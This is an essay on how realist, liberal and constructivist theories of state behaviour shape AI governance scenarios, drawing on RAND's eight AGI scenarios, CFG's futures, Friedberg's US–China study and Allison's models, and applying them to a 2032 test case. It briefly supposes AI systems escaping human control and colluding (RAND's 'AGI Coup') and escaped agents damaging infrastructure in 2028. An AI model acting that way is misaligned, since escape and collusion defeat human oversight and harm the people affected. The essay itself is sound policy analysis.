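# Using Rival International Relations Theories to Build AI Governance Scenarios

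## What are international relations priors, and how do they enter AI scenarios?

Governments, companies and research institutes write scenarios about advanced AI to prepare for several possible futures. Many of these scenarios concern governance, meaning who will set and enforce limits on the most capable AI systems. A governance future is one possible answer to that question at a later date. To derive a governance future from facts about the technology, an author also needs beliefs about how states behave. For example, a government that falls behind in AI might race to catch up, ask for a treaty or settle for second place, and no fact about chips or models determines which it will do. International relations, the academic study of world politics, has several competing theories of how states behave, and scenario authors often rely on one or more of them without saying so.

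An international relations prior is a belief about how states behave that an analyst holds before examining the evidence on a particular case. The word comes from statistics, where a prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing new data. A prior about states can be much vaguer, though analysts can also attach probabilities to theories. Two people may agree on every fact about AI in 2026 and still write different scenarios for 2032, because one expects rivals to cheat on any agreement and the other expects them to keep agreements that both sides can monitor.

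### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

Futures researchers have long complained that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found considerable agreement. Their composite definition describes a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future that refers to external forces and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. EFRAG's *Scenario*, a shorter definition from the glossary of a European corporate reporting body, bases a scenario on consistent assumptions about driving forces and relationships. Beliefs about how states behave are mostly assumptions about relationships.

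A forecast estimates what will happen, often with a probability attached. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the whole system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable as the world changes. Futures thinking, by contrast, allows the system itself to change. The distinction is less clear in writing about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a story, but their stated goal was predictive accuracy. The research group Convergence Analysis treats scenarios and forecasts as complementary, since a set of scenarios can show which questions are worth forecasting.

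A driver is a fact or trend that shapes the future, such as the size of one country's AI lead. Turning drivers into scenarios usually begins with a workshop, where participants list drivers and place each one on a grid. The grid in *Driver Mapping*, a worksheet for the UK toolkit, plots importance against certainty. Drivers that are both important and uncertain become "critical uncertainties", which groups turn into axes using the companion worksheet, *Scenarios*. An axis is a range of answers to one uncertain question, and combining the ends of two axes gives four scenarios.

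Each added axis multiplies the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis describes one study of EU competition law whose variables allow 486 combinations, and another, with 14 parameters, that allows 15,116,544. Nobody writes that many scenarios, so writers have to discard most combinations, and for that they need a view about which ones could really happen.

Methods that vary the theory hold every driver fixed, including the uncertain ones, and change the assumptions that connect drivers to outcomes.

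### Realism, liberalism and constructivism

A lens is any theory or model that an analyst uses to interpret the drivers. Some lenses are narrow, such as Graham Allison's models of governments as collections of organisations or of bargaining officials. A paradigm is a broad family of theories, and three paradigms dominate most textbooks. Theorists within each paradigm disagree, so the description below covers the core ideas they share.

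Realists see states, above all the great powers, as the main actors. No authority stands above states to enforce promises, a condition realists call anarchy. States therefore want security first, and they judge their security by their power relative to others. Kenneth Waltz gave this view its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). One consequence is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, so they respond in kind even if nobody intended to attack. States still cooperate when they ally against a common threat, or when a dominant power imposes order because order suits it. But each party worries that the other will cheat or gain more from the deal, and agreements tend to last only as long as the balance of power behind them.

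Liberalism, which in this field has little to do with party politics, holds that firms, voters, ministries and international organisations all affect what a state does. States want prosperity as well as safety, and how much they want of each depends on whose interests prevail at home. Liberals think governments often accept deals that benefit both sides, even when the other side gains somewhat more. They stress lack of information as an obstacle, since a government that cannot see whether its partner complies has reason to hold back. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help by making agreements easier to negotiate and cheating easier to detect, and that they can therefore outlast the dominant power that founded them.

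Constructivists ask why states want what they want. They treat states as actors, along with the officials, scientists and campaigners who change what states regard as normal, shameful or threatening. Alexander Wendt put the central claim in the title of a 1992 article, "Anarchy is what states make of it". He later gave the example that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Washington regards Britain as a friend. On this view, cooperation becomes possible when governments come to see each other as partners, or to see some act as one that no decent state commits. They may never do so, and shared ideas can also keep two states enemies.

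The past record of these families of theory gives no strong reason to rely on any one of them to predict the future. Coward, Paterson and colleagues (2024), in *On the horizon*, recall that realists, who had the greatest ambition to predict, foresaw neither the end of the Cold War nor the shape of the world that followed. They also point out that planners and scenario-builders rely on assumptions about who the world's actors are and how they behave, for example that states will form collective security organisations such as NATO to solve the security dilemma.

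### What RAND's eight scenarios vary and what they hold fixed

In July 2025, the US research organisation RAND published one of the fuller sets of AI scenarios, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, is possible and will be transformative. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest impact rather than the most likely ones.

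The scenarios vary along two axes. The first is the degree of centralisation, meaning whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads. The second is the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

| Scenario | Developers | Result | An assumption that carries much of the story |
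|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | US gains | Allies stay together on chip controls and common rules |
| Cold War 2 | Several | US adversaries gain | AGI stays expensive, and Washington and Beijing each try to deny it to the other |
| The Wild Frontier | Several | Both lose power | AGI is cheap, and states cannot stop its spread |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | Halt | An AI accident leads to a treaty, which both powers then evade |
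| The New '90s | One | US gains | AI favours attack over defence, so Washington takes direct control |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China gains | AGI helps authoritarian governments more than democratic ones |
| The AGI Coup | One | Both lose power | AI systems escape human control and collude |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Halt | China fears permanent decline and turns to force or the threat of it |

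The stories vary along the two axes and also in the cost of building AGI, the balance between attack and defence, the tie between government and industry, and the success of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Pavel and colleagues also list the assumptions behind each story, which is more than many scenario authors do. The political setting, however, stays nearly constant. The United States and China are the leading rivals almost throughout, and national power is the measure of every outcome.

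A prior can enter through that yardstick. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth result, in which AGI strengthens both the United States and its adversaries relative to everyone else, but folded it into the first two because such gains, they write, often tend "to favor one side". A realist would agree that the difference between the two gains is what matters. A liberal would give the case its own column, because two governments that both benefit from an arrangement have a reason to protect it. There may also be a more ordinary reason for the choice. The scenarios are for US policymakers, who naturally want to know what happens to US power, and the interviewees singled out centralisation as a variable that policy could influence. An axis has the same effect on the list of futures whether it reflects the client's question or the author's theory.

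An earlier stage of the project shows how much the choice of axis affects the scenarios. The interviewers first presented outcomes about governance, including a "New Renaissance" in which AGI development continues under effective controls. Some interviewees favoured a "CERN for AI", a single multilateral body that would do the development itself, modelled on the European physics laboratory. In the final eight scenarios, when development continues under controls, those controls belong to the United States or its allies. No scenario has the United States and China jointly running anything. This omission may be deliberate, since many interviewees doubted that global governance was feasible, but a reader who sees only the final table would not know that the option had been raised.

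Priors also enter through the choice of actors. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner to the 2025 report, sorted futures by who controls AI: US companies in the lead, a takeover by the US government, a Chinese breakthrough, and a consortium of governments, firms and civil society. Firms could win in that set. In the 2025 set companies remain important, and a handful of them build the systems in The AGI Coup, but no column records a gain for them. Other reports choose the actors in the research question itself. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets aside whether AGI will emerge and asks how it would shape competition between the United States and China. The question is sensible, and it puts two states at the centre before the analysis begins.

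Priors also enter in a third way, through causal links, where they are probably hardest to spot because a good story makes its links feel inevitable. A mechanism is a causal process that connects a driver to an outcome, such as fear of a rival's lead causing a state to race. The Corked Bottle combines two mechanisms. First, an AI accident damages critical infrastructure and frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres, as a liberal would expect. Then both great powers secretly carry on because each suspects the other and verification is patchy, which is close to realist reasoning. Pavel and colleagues call the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. They state that the rivalry between the two powers is unaltered, and a constructivist would ask why a shared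 catastrophe didn't change it.

Mushroom Cloud Computing also ends in a halt, but it begins with a growing US lead and moves towards war, whereas that story begins with an accident among several close competitors and leads to a treaty. Because both the facts and the behaviour of states differ, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from the technology and how much from the theory. Separating the two would require running the same accident, or the same US lead, through more than one account of how states respond. The RAND set was not meant to do this. Pavel and colleagues say that it is not exhaustive, that it may inherit their interviewees' blind spots, and that it may lean towards technical factors because most of the interviewees were AI experts.

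The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) provides another example. It built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, then discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG excluded any escalating US–China race in a world where AI cannot yet automate AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without that capability. Fixing these two parameters removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The exclusion rests on a claim about what makes governments afraid, and a realist who thinks that states compete over much smaller advantages would reject it.

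CFG also recorded a case in which challenging a prior changed its set of scenarios. The first drafts assumed that an escalating arms race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts suggested that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long, polarised standoff, so the team added that as a second ending without having to change the events leading up to the split.

Formal models have the same sensitivity, but it is easier to see. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race to AGI as a series of games with explicit payoffs, and finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes accumulating shared risks such as misuse or loss of control. The algebra cannot show whether real governments weigh those risks as the model does.

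Assumptions of this kind affect advice as well as stories. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended US government responses to the arrival of AGI. Those who believed that AGI gives a decisive benefit to whoever gets it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. That belief is partly about technology and partly about what a rival would do with a lead.

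### The test case

Methods are easier to compare when they are applied to the same example. The test case is the question of who sets and enforces limits on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) in 2032. It has four drivers.

1. US firms lead, and Chinese developers are some months behind.
2. AI speeds up AI research.
3. Each government can count the other's large computing clusters but cannot check what developers train on them.
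4. In 2028, escaped AI agents damage infrastructure in several countries.

The first driver describes the present. Experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed generally put the United States ahead as of 2025, and nearly all placed China second. The order is the same in December 2026. Epoch AI's "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) reported that models from two US firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tied at the top of its capability index. The best Chinese models trail by some months. Sources quoted in Reuters' "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026) disagreed about why the gap has narrowed, but none disputed that it has. CFG calls a US lead narrow when it is under a year, so the current lead is narrow.

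Evidence for the second driver is more recent and less consistent. The evaluation group METR estimated in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. But Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The driver specifies only the direction of the effect, so it does not require the threefold speed-up by which CFG defines automated AI research.

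The third and fourth drivers are stipulations. The 2028 accident resembles the one that opens The Corked Bottle. CFG's "Diplomacy" scenarios also have a major AI incident in 2028, after which the growth of training runs slows sharply. In both, the accident leads to restraint. The test case keeps the accident but leaves open what the response is, who built the agents, and whom governments blame.

The four drivers are "fixed" in the sense that every lens starts from the same ones, but they can change before 2032. Pavel and colleagues admit that their two axes interact, since political decisions can change how centralised AI development is. The third driver has the same weakness, because governments that wanted to verify each other's training runs could fund research into how to do it. A lens may therefore predict that verification will improve by 2032, as long as it explains how.

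There are six starting outcomes.

| Outcome | Who sets the limits | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | Nobody, beyond what each developer chooses for itself | Nobody |
| US-led bloc | The United States and its allies | Bloc members, through control of chips and market access |
| US–China bargain | The two governments | Each government at home, while watching the other |
| Treaty with an inspecting agency | A wide group of states | An international agency with inspectors |
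| Rules set by firms | The leading developers, jointly | The developers themselves |
| National control of laboratories | Each government, for the laboratories on its territory | The same government, by direct command |

Real arrangements could overlap. A government might take over its laboratories and then race, or sign a treaty and carry it out through national control. When they do overlap, we label the arrangement by who sets the limits that bind the leading developers in practice. The results of applying a method to this case only illustrate the method and are not evidence about 2032.

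The list contains priors of its own. Its rule-makers are all governments or firms, mostly governments. It has no obvious place for The Wild Frontier, where the technology spreads to actors whom nobody governs, or for The AGI Coup, where the AI systems make the rules. A war over AI would also fit none of the six outcomes. The list is therefore only a starting point, and a method may add outcomes to it.

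## What happens when the same AI drivers are read through realism, liberalism and constructivism?

The simplest way to vary the theory is to interpret the same set of drivers through each paradigm in turn and write down the resulting outcome. This takes five steps.

1. Write out the drivers, with dates and quantities where possible, and leave them alone from then on.
2. For each paradigm, name the actors that matter, what they want, and the mechanism by which the drivers change their behaviour.
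3. Write the causal chain from the drivers to an outcome, one link to a sentence, so that a reader can object to a single link.
4. Choose an indicator, meaning an observable event that would be more likely under this paradigm than under another, and give it a date.
5. Mark every question that the paradigm cannot answer. Authors tend to fill these gaps by intuition, which lets another prior in.

Authors often don't start from a common set of drivers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers on the race to AGI, and two of them reach opposite conclusions about speed. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself makes firms and governments cut corners. They may disagree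 about mechanisms, but they may also have different technologies in mind, because the editors did not ask contributors to share a definition of AGI or of racing. If both papers had used the same drivers, a reader could tell which explanation was right.

Going through the theories one by one is not enough either. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) apply realism, liberalism, constructivism and half a dozen other theories to AI, but they mostly ask how each theory should change in response to AI. They state that they are not testing the theories against each other.

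*Theories of International Politics and Zombies* (Drezner, 2022), a humorous textbook, comes closer to the procedure. It asks what would happen to world politics if the dead rose and began to eat the living. Its realists see little difference between a zombie state and a human one. In a passage reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Dan Drezner Provides the Quote of the Day* (2011), humans lust for power and zombies for flesh, and both are scarce. Realists therefore expect the two to coexist. Liberals expect governments to build an imperfect but useful regime against the zombies, perhaps, as Inside Higher Ed reports, a World Zombie Organization. For constructivists, much depends on what people have learned to expect of one another in a crisis. A reviewer quoted on Princeton University Press's page for the book picked out the advice to destroy all zombie films before anybody copies the selfish characters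 in them.

Zombie films usually reach the apocalypse quickly, but Drezner pointed out, in an extract in The Dish's *Toward An International Relations Theory Of Zombies* (2010), that international relations theories give a much wider variety of endings. Nobody has evidence about zombies, so the endings can differ only because the theories do. For the same reason, the exercise cannot show which theory is right.

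### Friedberg's six positions

Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, had already done something similar with real countries. In *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, Friedberg (2005) asked whether conflict between the United States and China was inevitable. He noticed that most experts took their arguments from one of the three main paradigms, but that those who shared a paradigm often disagreed about the future. So he divided each paradigm into an optimistic and a pessimistic variant and identified the causal mechanisms behind each of the six positions.

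Realist pessimists reason from the growth of Chinese power. They expect a state that grows stronger to want more, the established power to resist, and each side's precautions to alarm the other. Realist optimists accept this logic but make different assumptions. China's growth might slow, and its leaders might want little beyond security close to home. The security dilemma might also be mild, because both countries have nuclear weapons, and because the United States is strongest at sea and China on land, so each can defend itself without much threatening the other. The political scientist Charles Glaser later argued along these lines. *Will China's Rise Lead to War?* (China-US Focus, 2011) summarises his essay as finding grounds for optimism in realism, so long as Washington does not exaggerate the risks posed by China's growing power.

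Liberals disagree mostly about what happens inside the United States and China. The optimists expected trade to give both countries a stake in peace, international institutions to draw China in, and prosperity to make it more democratic, which would remove a cause of war because established democracies rarely fight one another. The pessimists focus on the existing regimes. An authoritarian government that doubts its own support may turn to nationalism, and a country partway through a transition to democracy may be more warlike than one that has completed the transition or never begun it. Americans also tend to distrust undemocratic governments regardless of what those governments do.

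Constructivists differ over how easily identities change. Optimists expect regular contact in international bodies to soften Chinese and American officials' views of each other and each country's habits of thought about the use of force. Pessimists think such ideas are rigid and that a crisis, for instance over Taiwan, could harden them further. Friedberg writes that constructivists think either outcome is possible.

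An analyst's paradigm therefore does not determine the forecast. A realist must also estimate China's power and aims, and how severe the security dilemma is. A liberal must judge what the two regimes are like and where they are heading, and a constructivist must judge whether identities will soften. Reversing one of these judgements can reverse the forecast within the same paradigm, so a scenario author who labels a story "realist" has stated only part of what it assumes.

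Some of these judgements are about the drivers. How fast the Chinese economy grows is an empirical question, so two realists who disagree about it would have to settle it in the first step of the procedure. They could still disagree afterwards about China's aims and the security dilemma. Holding the drivers fixed therefore removes some of the disagreement that Friedberg found within realism and shows how much of it was theoretical.

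Friedberg then asked what would happen if several of these forces acted at once, which is a simple form of analytic eclecticism (combining causes from different theories). He considered three possibilities. One force might overwhelm the rest. Forces that push in the same direction might add up, as when a shift in power and a clash between regimes feed the same rivalry. Or forces that push in opposite directions might offset each other. He leaned towards the last possibility and expected a bounded competition, in which things like trade and nuclear weapons would keep the two countries' rivalry within limits.

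### How the forecast held up

Bounded competition still describes the relationship fairly well in 2026, although competition is far greater than in 2005. In *Détente 2.0*, McFaul traces the hardening of US policy from the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia" in 2011 to the first Trump administration, which labelled China a "revisionist power" in 2017. Chivvis (2024) thought that war had become thinkable and perhaps even likely within a decade.

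Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel...* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November they promised more cooperation on AI, days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology. They have until January 10 to extend their trade truce, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

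Friedberg deserves some credit, but only a war or a real friendship would have refuted his forecast. It is consistent with the wary trading partners of 2005, the tariff war of 2025 and the hug at the airport in Shenzhen.

The limits on the rivalry also came partly from a mechanism that liberal optimists did not expect. They thought trade would restrain both governments because both would profit from peace. In the interview *Aaron Friedberg on Fallout from the China Summit* (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2026), Friedberg recalled that China's tighter export controls on rare earth minerals in October 2025 caused widespread economic disruption and seem to have led to the truce. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise describes a contest over who depends on whom. If they are right, trade restrained the United States because China could use it to do harm, which is closer to realism. The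 main reason to write out each link in the causal chain is that anyone who checked only the outcome would have wrongly credited the liberal optimists' mechanism.

Friedberg later became more pessimistic. In *Aaron Friedberg's Position*, an essay published in The National Interest around 2011, he attributed the rivalry to the changing balance of power and the difference between the two regimes, not merely to misperception. In the terms of his earlier study, this view combines realist pessimism with liberal pessimism.

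In *Getting China Wrong* (2022), Aaron Friedberg judged that engagement, the American policy built on liberal optimism, had failed. In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, he said American officials had expected China to come to support the existing international system, rely increasingly on markets, and eventually liberalise its politics. Chinese leaders feared political liberalisation and worked to prevent it. Friedberg regards engagement as a reasonable gamble, but he criticises officials for making too little effort to check whether it was working. They could have done so with a few indicators and dates.

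In May 2026 he still called the relationship "profoundly competitive", but he could not tell what the US strategy was, or whether there was one, and he thought President Trump cared mainly about trade deals. This is a problem for all six positions, which derive a state's goals from its power, regime or identity and have little room for a president who changes course. In November, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge. He may only have been being polite, but a theory that leaves out individual leaders cannot help an analyst decide whether he was.

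### The test case under six variants

Friedberg's positions concern peace and war, so they need some adapting to apply to who sets and enforces limits on frontier AI in 2032. The results below illustrate the procedure and are not findings. Every variant starts from the same four drivers: a narrow US lead, AI that speeds up AI research, computing clusters that each government can count but not see into, and the 2028 accident in which escaped agents damage infrastructure in several countries.

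**Realist pessimism.** A lead of some months matters a great deal if the leader's AI helps build the next generation and so widens the gap. Chinese officials cannot see what US developers are training, so they assume the worst. The accident shows both governments what such agents could do to an enemy, and each urges its developers on, which leads to an open race. If officials in Beijing come to believe that they will never catch up, they could use their count of US clusters to choose targets for an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a rival's breakthrough could motivate a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was never technically possible. This variant therefore adds an outcome to the six starting ones, in which one state imposes limits on another by sabotage or force.

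**Realist optimism.** Here officials reason more like James Fearon, who argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to free either country from its vulnerability to the other's nuclear weapons. On that view, a lead of some months does not threaten anyone's survival. Fearon worries more that AI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. Officials who share that worry treat the escaped agents as a common danger, and the two governments agree to limit the size of clusters because each can check size from outside. The US–Soviet arms agreement of 1972 set a precedent by capping missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then added warheads. A ceiling on clusters would have a similar weakness, since faster research lets developers do more with the same hardware.

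In the optimistic liberal scenario, firms and insurers in many countries lose money in the accident and press their governments for common rules. The governments hold back at first because they cannot tell whether others would comply. They fund research into ways of checking training runs, and when it succeeds, they set up an agency with inspectors.

The weak link is the one about successful research. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join to avoid being excluded from valuable markets. A liberal who accepts their argument would expect this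 mixed arrangement instead of the treaty, and the starting list has no row for it.

In the pessimistic liberal scenario, voters in democracies demand audits after the accident, and firms accept them in return for access to other democracies' markets. The Chinese government conceals whatever part its developers played, because an admission would damage its authority at home. American politicians find that hostility to Beijing wins votes, and the democracies go ahead with the audits as a US-led bloc, without China.

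In the optimistic constructivist scenario, engineers from both countries investigate the escaped agents together. They come to see releasing an agent that nobody can stop as a professional disgrace, and the leading developers jointly rule it out before governments act, so firms set the rules. Constructivism can explain why the engineers would feel ashamed, but it gives little guidance on what happens if one developer doesn't.

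In the pessimistic constructivist scenario, each public learns a version of the accident that blames the other country's political system. Each side comes to see only its own AI as safe, and other countries have to choose whose version to believe and whose rules to adopt. Two rival blocs form, each with its own limits. The starting list had a US-led bloc but no Chinese counterpart.

| Variant | Judgement added to the paradigm | Outcome in 2032 | Indicator by the end of 2029 |
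|---|---|---|---|
| Realist pessimism | A small lead can become decisive | Open race, or limits imposed by force (new) | Governments hide or scatter their clusters |
| Realist optimism | Nuclear deterrence holds whoever leads | US–China bargain | The two governments discuss a ceiling on cluster size |
| Liberal optimism | Checking training runs is feasible | Treaty with an inspecting agency, or a cartel of states and firms (new) | Both governments open a site to trial inspections |
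| Liberal pessimism | An authoritarian government will not disclose failures | US-led bloc | Allies tie market access to audits without inviting China |
| Constructivist optimism | Contact softens identities | Rules set by firms | US and Chinese developers condemn the same practice in the same terms |
| Constructivist pessimism | Crises harden identities | Two rival blocs (new) | Officials blame the accident on the other country's political system |

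Five of the six starting outcomes appear, along with three that were not on the list. The missing outcome is national control of laboratories. A government racing hard might well take over its laboratories, but realists usually treat the state as a single actor and have no particular reason to expect a takeover rather than generous contracts with private firms. Liberals and constructivists could build a path to national control, but they would need extra assumptions about ministries and companies that none of the six variants contains.

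The even spread of results is partly an artefact, since an author who hopes for six different futures will probably find them. Liberal pessimism could just as well end in an open race if US firms lobbied successfully against audits. But the exercise does show that the same driver can lead to opposite outcomes. A realist pessimist sees the count of clusters as a list of targets, while a realist optimist sees it as making an agreement possible.

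Good indicators are harder to find than outcomes. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 fits liberal optimism, but realist optimists would also expect two nuclear powers to want such a channel, and constructivist optimists would welcome the contact. Watching what happens to the channel if the trade truce lapses in January would be more informative. Liberals would expect both sides to keep it because it is useful to them. Many realists would expect one side to suspend it to pressure the other, as China suspended military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

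### Are the theories too loose?

Critics can object that a theory predicts nothing if it supports forecasts of both peace and war from the same facts. Every paradigm in Friedberg's study supports at least two forecasts. Scholars also rarely abandon a theory when it fails. Ndzendze and Marwala observe that theories of international relations accumulate and go through lulls and revivals, but that scholars do not eliminate them. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a reply to Friedberg's 2022 book, has the subtitle "It just hasn't succeeded yet." That may be true, since South Korea and Taiwan took decades to become democracies, but without a deadline no evidence could count against it.

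One reply is that a paradigm is a source of predictions and becomes testable only when someone adds the missing judgements. The three expectations behind engagement were fairly definite, and with dates attached they could have been publicly proved wrong. The same is true of the indicators in the table. This reply seems right, but it means that much of the resulting prediction comes from the analyst who supplied the judgements. An easy check is to give two people the same drivers and the same variant and have them write their chains separately. If one arrives at a treaty and the other at a race, the theory did little to determine the prediction.

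Another reply is that scenario authors want a wider range of futures and do not need to know which theory is true. Even a loose theory can lead them to a future nobody had thought of, as constructivist pessimism did with two rival blocs. That justifies adding the future to a list, but it is no reason to think the future likely, so authors who use the paradigms this way should not rank the results.

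### Do analysts caricature theories they reject?

The other objection is that few analysts know all three paradigms equally well, so most are likely to write a strong chain for their own theory and weak ones for its rivals. The comparison then confirms what they already believed.

A reviewer for the academic blog Duck of Minerva, a friend of Drezner's, objected that his book concentrates on theories of rational choice and nearly leaves out identity and language. Feminist theory gets two footnotes. The reviewer also quotes another critic who found the book "pretty unfair to social constructivism", but grants that Drezner never claimed to cover everything and that the book is partly a parody. In *De-ComposingConstructing the Zombie Menace* (Duck of Minerva, 2010), a response to Drezner's earlier magazine article, the political scientist Charli Carpenter suggested what a constructivist might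 have contributed, such as cultural reasons why policymakers had neglected the threat. A planner would learn more from that than from advice about destroying films.

Serious writing has the same problem in a milder form. Henry Kissinger's *The Future of U.S.–Chinese Relations* cites Friedberg as an example of those who think that conflict with China grows out of its domestic structure. Friedberg does think so, but his essay of about 2011 gives equal weight to the shift in power. An analyst who relied on Kissinger's passage would write down a purely liberal chain for an argument that is at least half realist.

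Friedberg's pairs partly guard against caricature, because anyone who has to write both an optimistic and a pessimistic version of a rival paradigm must find out what its adherents disagree about. Friedberg had recently worked on national security for Vice President Dick Cheney, yet he gave the optimists in each school a case they could recognise. A team can also show each chain to someone who holds the theory and ask which link they would change. A small team may have neither the time nor access to such people, but it could at least start with the chain for the theory it likes least, before it has a favourite outcome to defend.

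## What changes when governments are treated as organisations and rival officials?

None of the six paradigm variants led to national control of laboratories, because none of them included the ministries and officials who would have to take the laboratories over. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, developed a way to include them in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). He argued that nearly everyone explains foreign policy by asking what a country wanted and showing that its action was a sensible way to get it. He called this Model I and proposed two alternatives. In Model II, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations that follow their own routines, and in Model III, it is a group of officials who bargain with one another. The paper became a journal article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

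Allison compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen but can't see who is moving the pieces. Most viewers would assume that a single player was trying to win. After several games, they might suspect that separate organisations were moving their own pieces by fixed plans, or that several players were bargaining over every move. The player in charge of a rook might sacrifice a colleague's knight to become the king's chief guardian.

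| | Model I: one rational chooser | Model II: organisations | Model III: rival officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A choice by the nation | The output of an organisation | The result of bargaining inside the government |
| Pattern of inference | If a country did something, it had a goal that the action served best | If an organisation does something today, it had a routine for something very similar yesterday | If a government did something, the action came out of bargaining among people with different aims and unequal power |
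| Evidence needed | The strategic situation, official statements and government papers | The procedures, budgets and past behaviour of each organisation | Interviews with many participants, before their memories fade |

The evidence for Model III is the hardest to get. Documents tend to leave out the bargaining, and each participant knows only a small part of what happened. Allison quoted one expert who, if forced to choose, would discard the documents and keep a few late and partial interviews.

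### Three accounts of the blockade of Cuba

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Eight days later, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. Allison used each model to explain why the United States responded with a blockade.

An analyst using Model I weighs the options as the United States might have. Diplomatic protests would have given the Soviets time to finish the missiles. A secret approach to Fidel Castro would have achieved little, since the missiles belonged to the Soviet Union. An invasion would have set American troops against 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might not have destroyed every missile. A blockade was firm but fell short of an attack, took place where the US Navy was strongest, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

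With Model II the questions are smaller, such as why the Americans found the missiles when they did. The committee in charge of spy flights approved one over western Cuba on 4 October, but the CIA and the Air Force then argued over whose pilots should fly it, and ten days passed before it took place. Kennedy speculated that if the photographs had arrived a week later still, his government would probably have chosen less prudently. Routines also limited the options. Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force classed the missiles as mobile and planned an attack of up to 500 flights, so the small strike was ruled out. A week later, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days. Published accounts say that Kennedy ordered the Navy's blockade ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the time and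 place of the first boarding that the ships had probably stayed where the Navy first put them, though he admitted that the evidence was unclear.

Model III attributes the blockade to the coalition that formed behind it. President Kennedy at first wanted an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed one because he feared nuclear war. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected to a surprise attack that would resemble Pearl Harbor, and Theodore Sorensen, a close aide, sided with them. The president trusted these three advisers most, and he was uneasy about some of those who favoured an air strike. Allison argued that if the same crisis had come in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have taken part in the decision, and an air strike would most probably have followed. The model appeals to scenario authors mainly because they can change the outcome by changing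 who decides, while keeping the strategic problem the same.

Kessler (2003), in *Military Intervention*, a dissertation on superpowers' decisions to use force, notes that when Allison revised the book in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow, they acknowledged that several of the original explanations were wrong. For example, Allison had thought that the State Department ignored an order from Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey, which illustrated Model II well, but it now appears that Kennedy never gave the order.

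### Linstone's version for technology

In the late 1970s the systems scientist Harold Linstone adapted Allison's ideas for decisions about complex technologies. Linstone's *The Multiple Perspective Approach* describes three perspectives. The technical perspective (T) relies on data, models and the search for an optimal solution. The organisational perspective (O) concerns whether something needs to be done and who needs to do it. The personal perspective (P) is one individual's view, including that person's intuitions, ambitions and fears. These do not match Allison's models exactly, because Linstone puts both bargaining and routine under O and limits P to what is particular to an individual.

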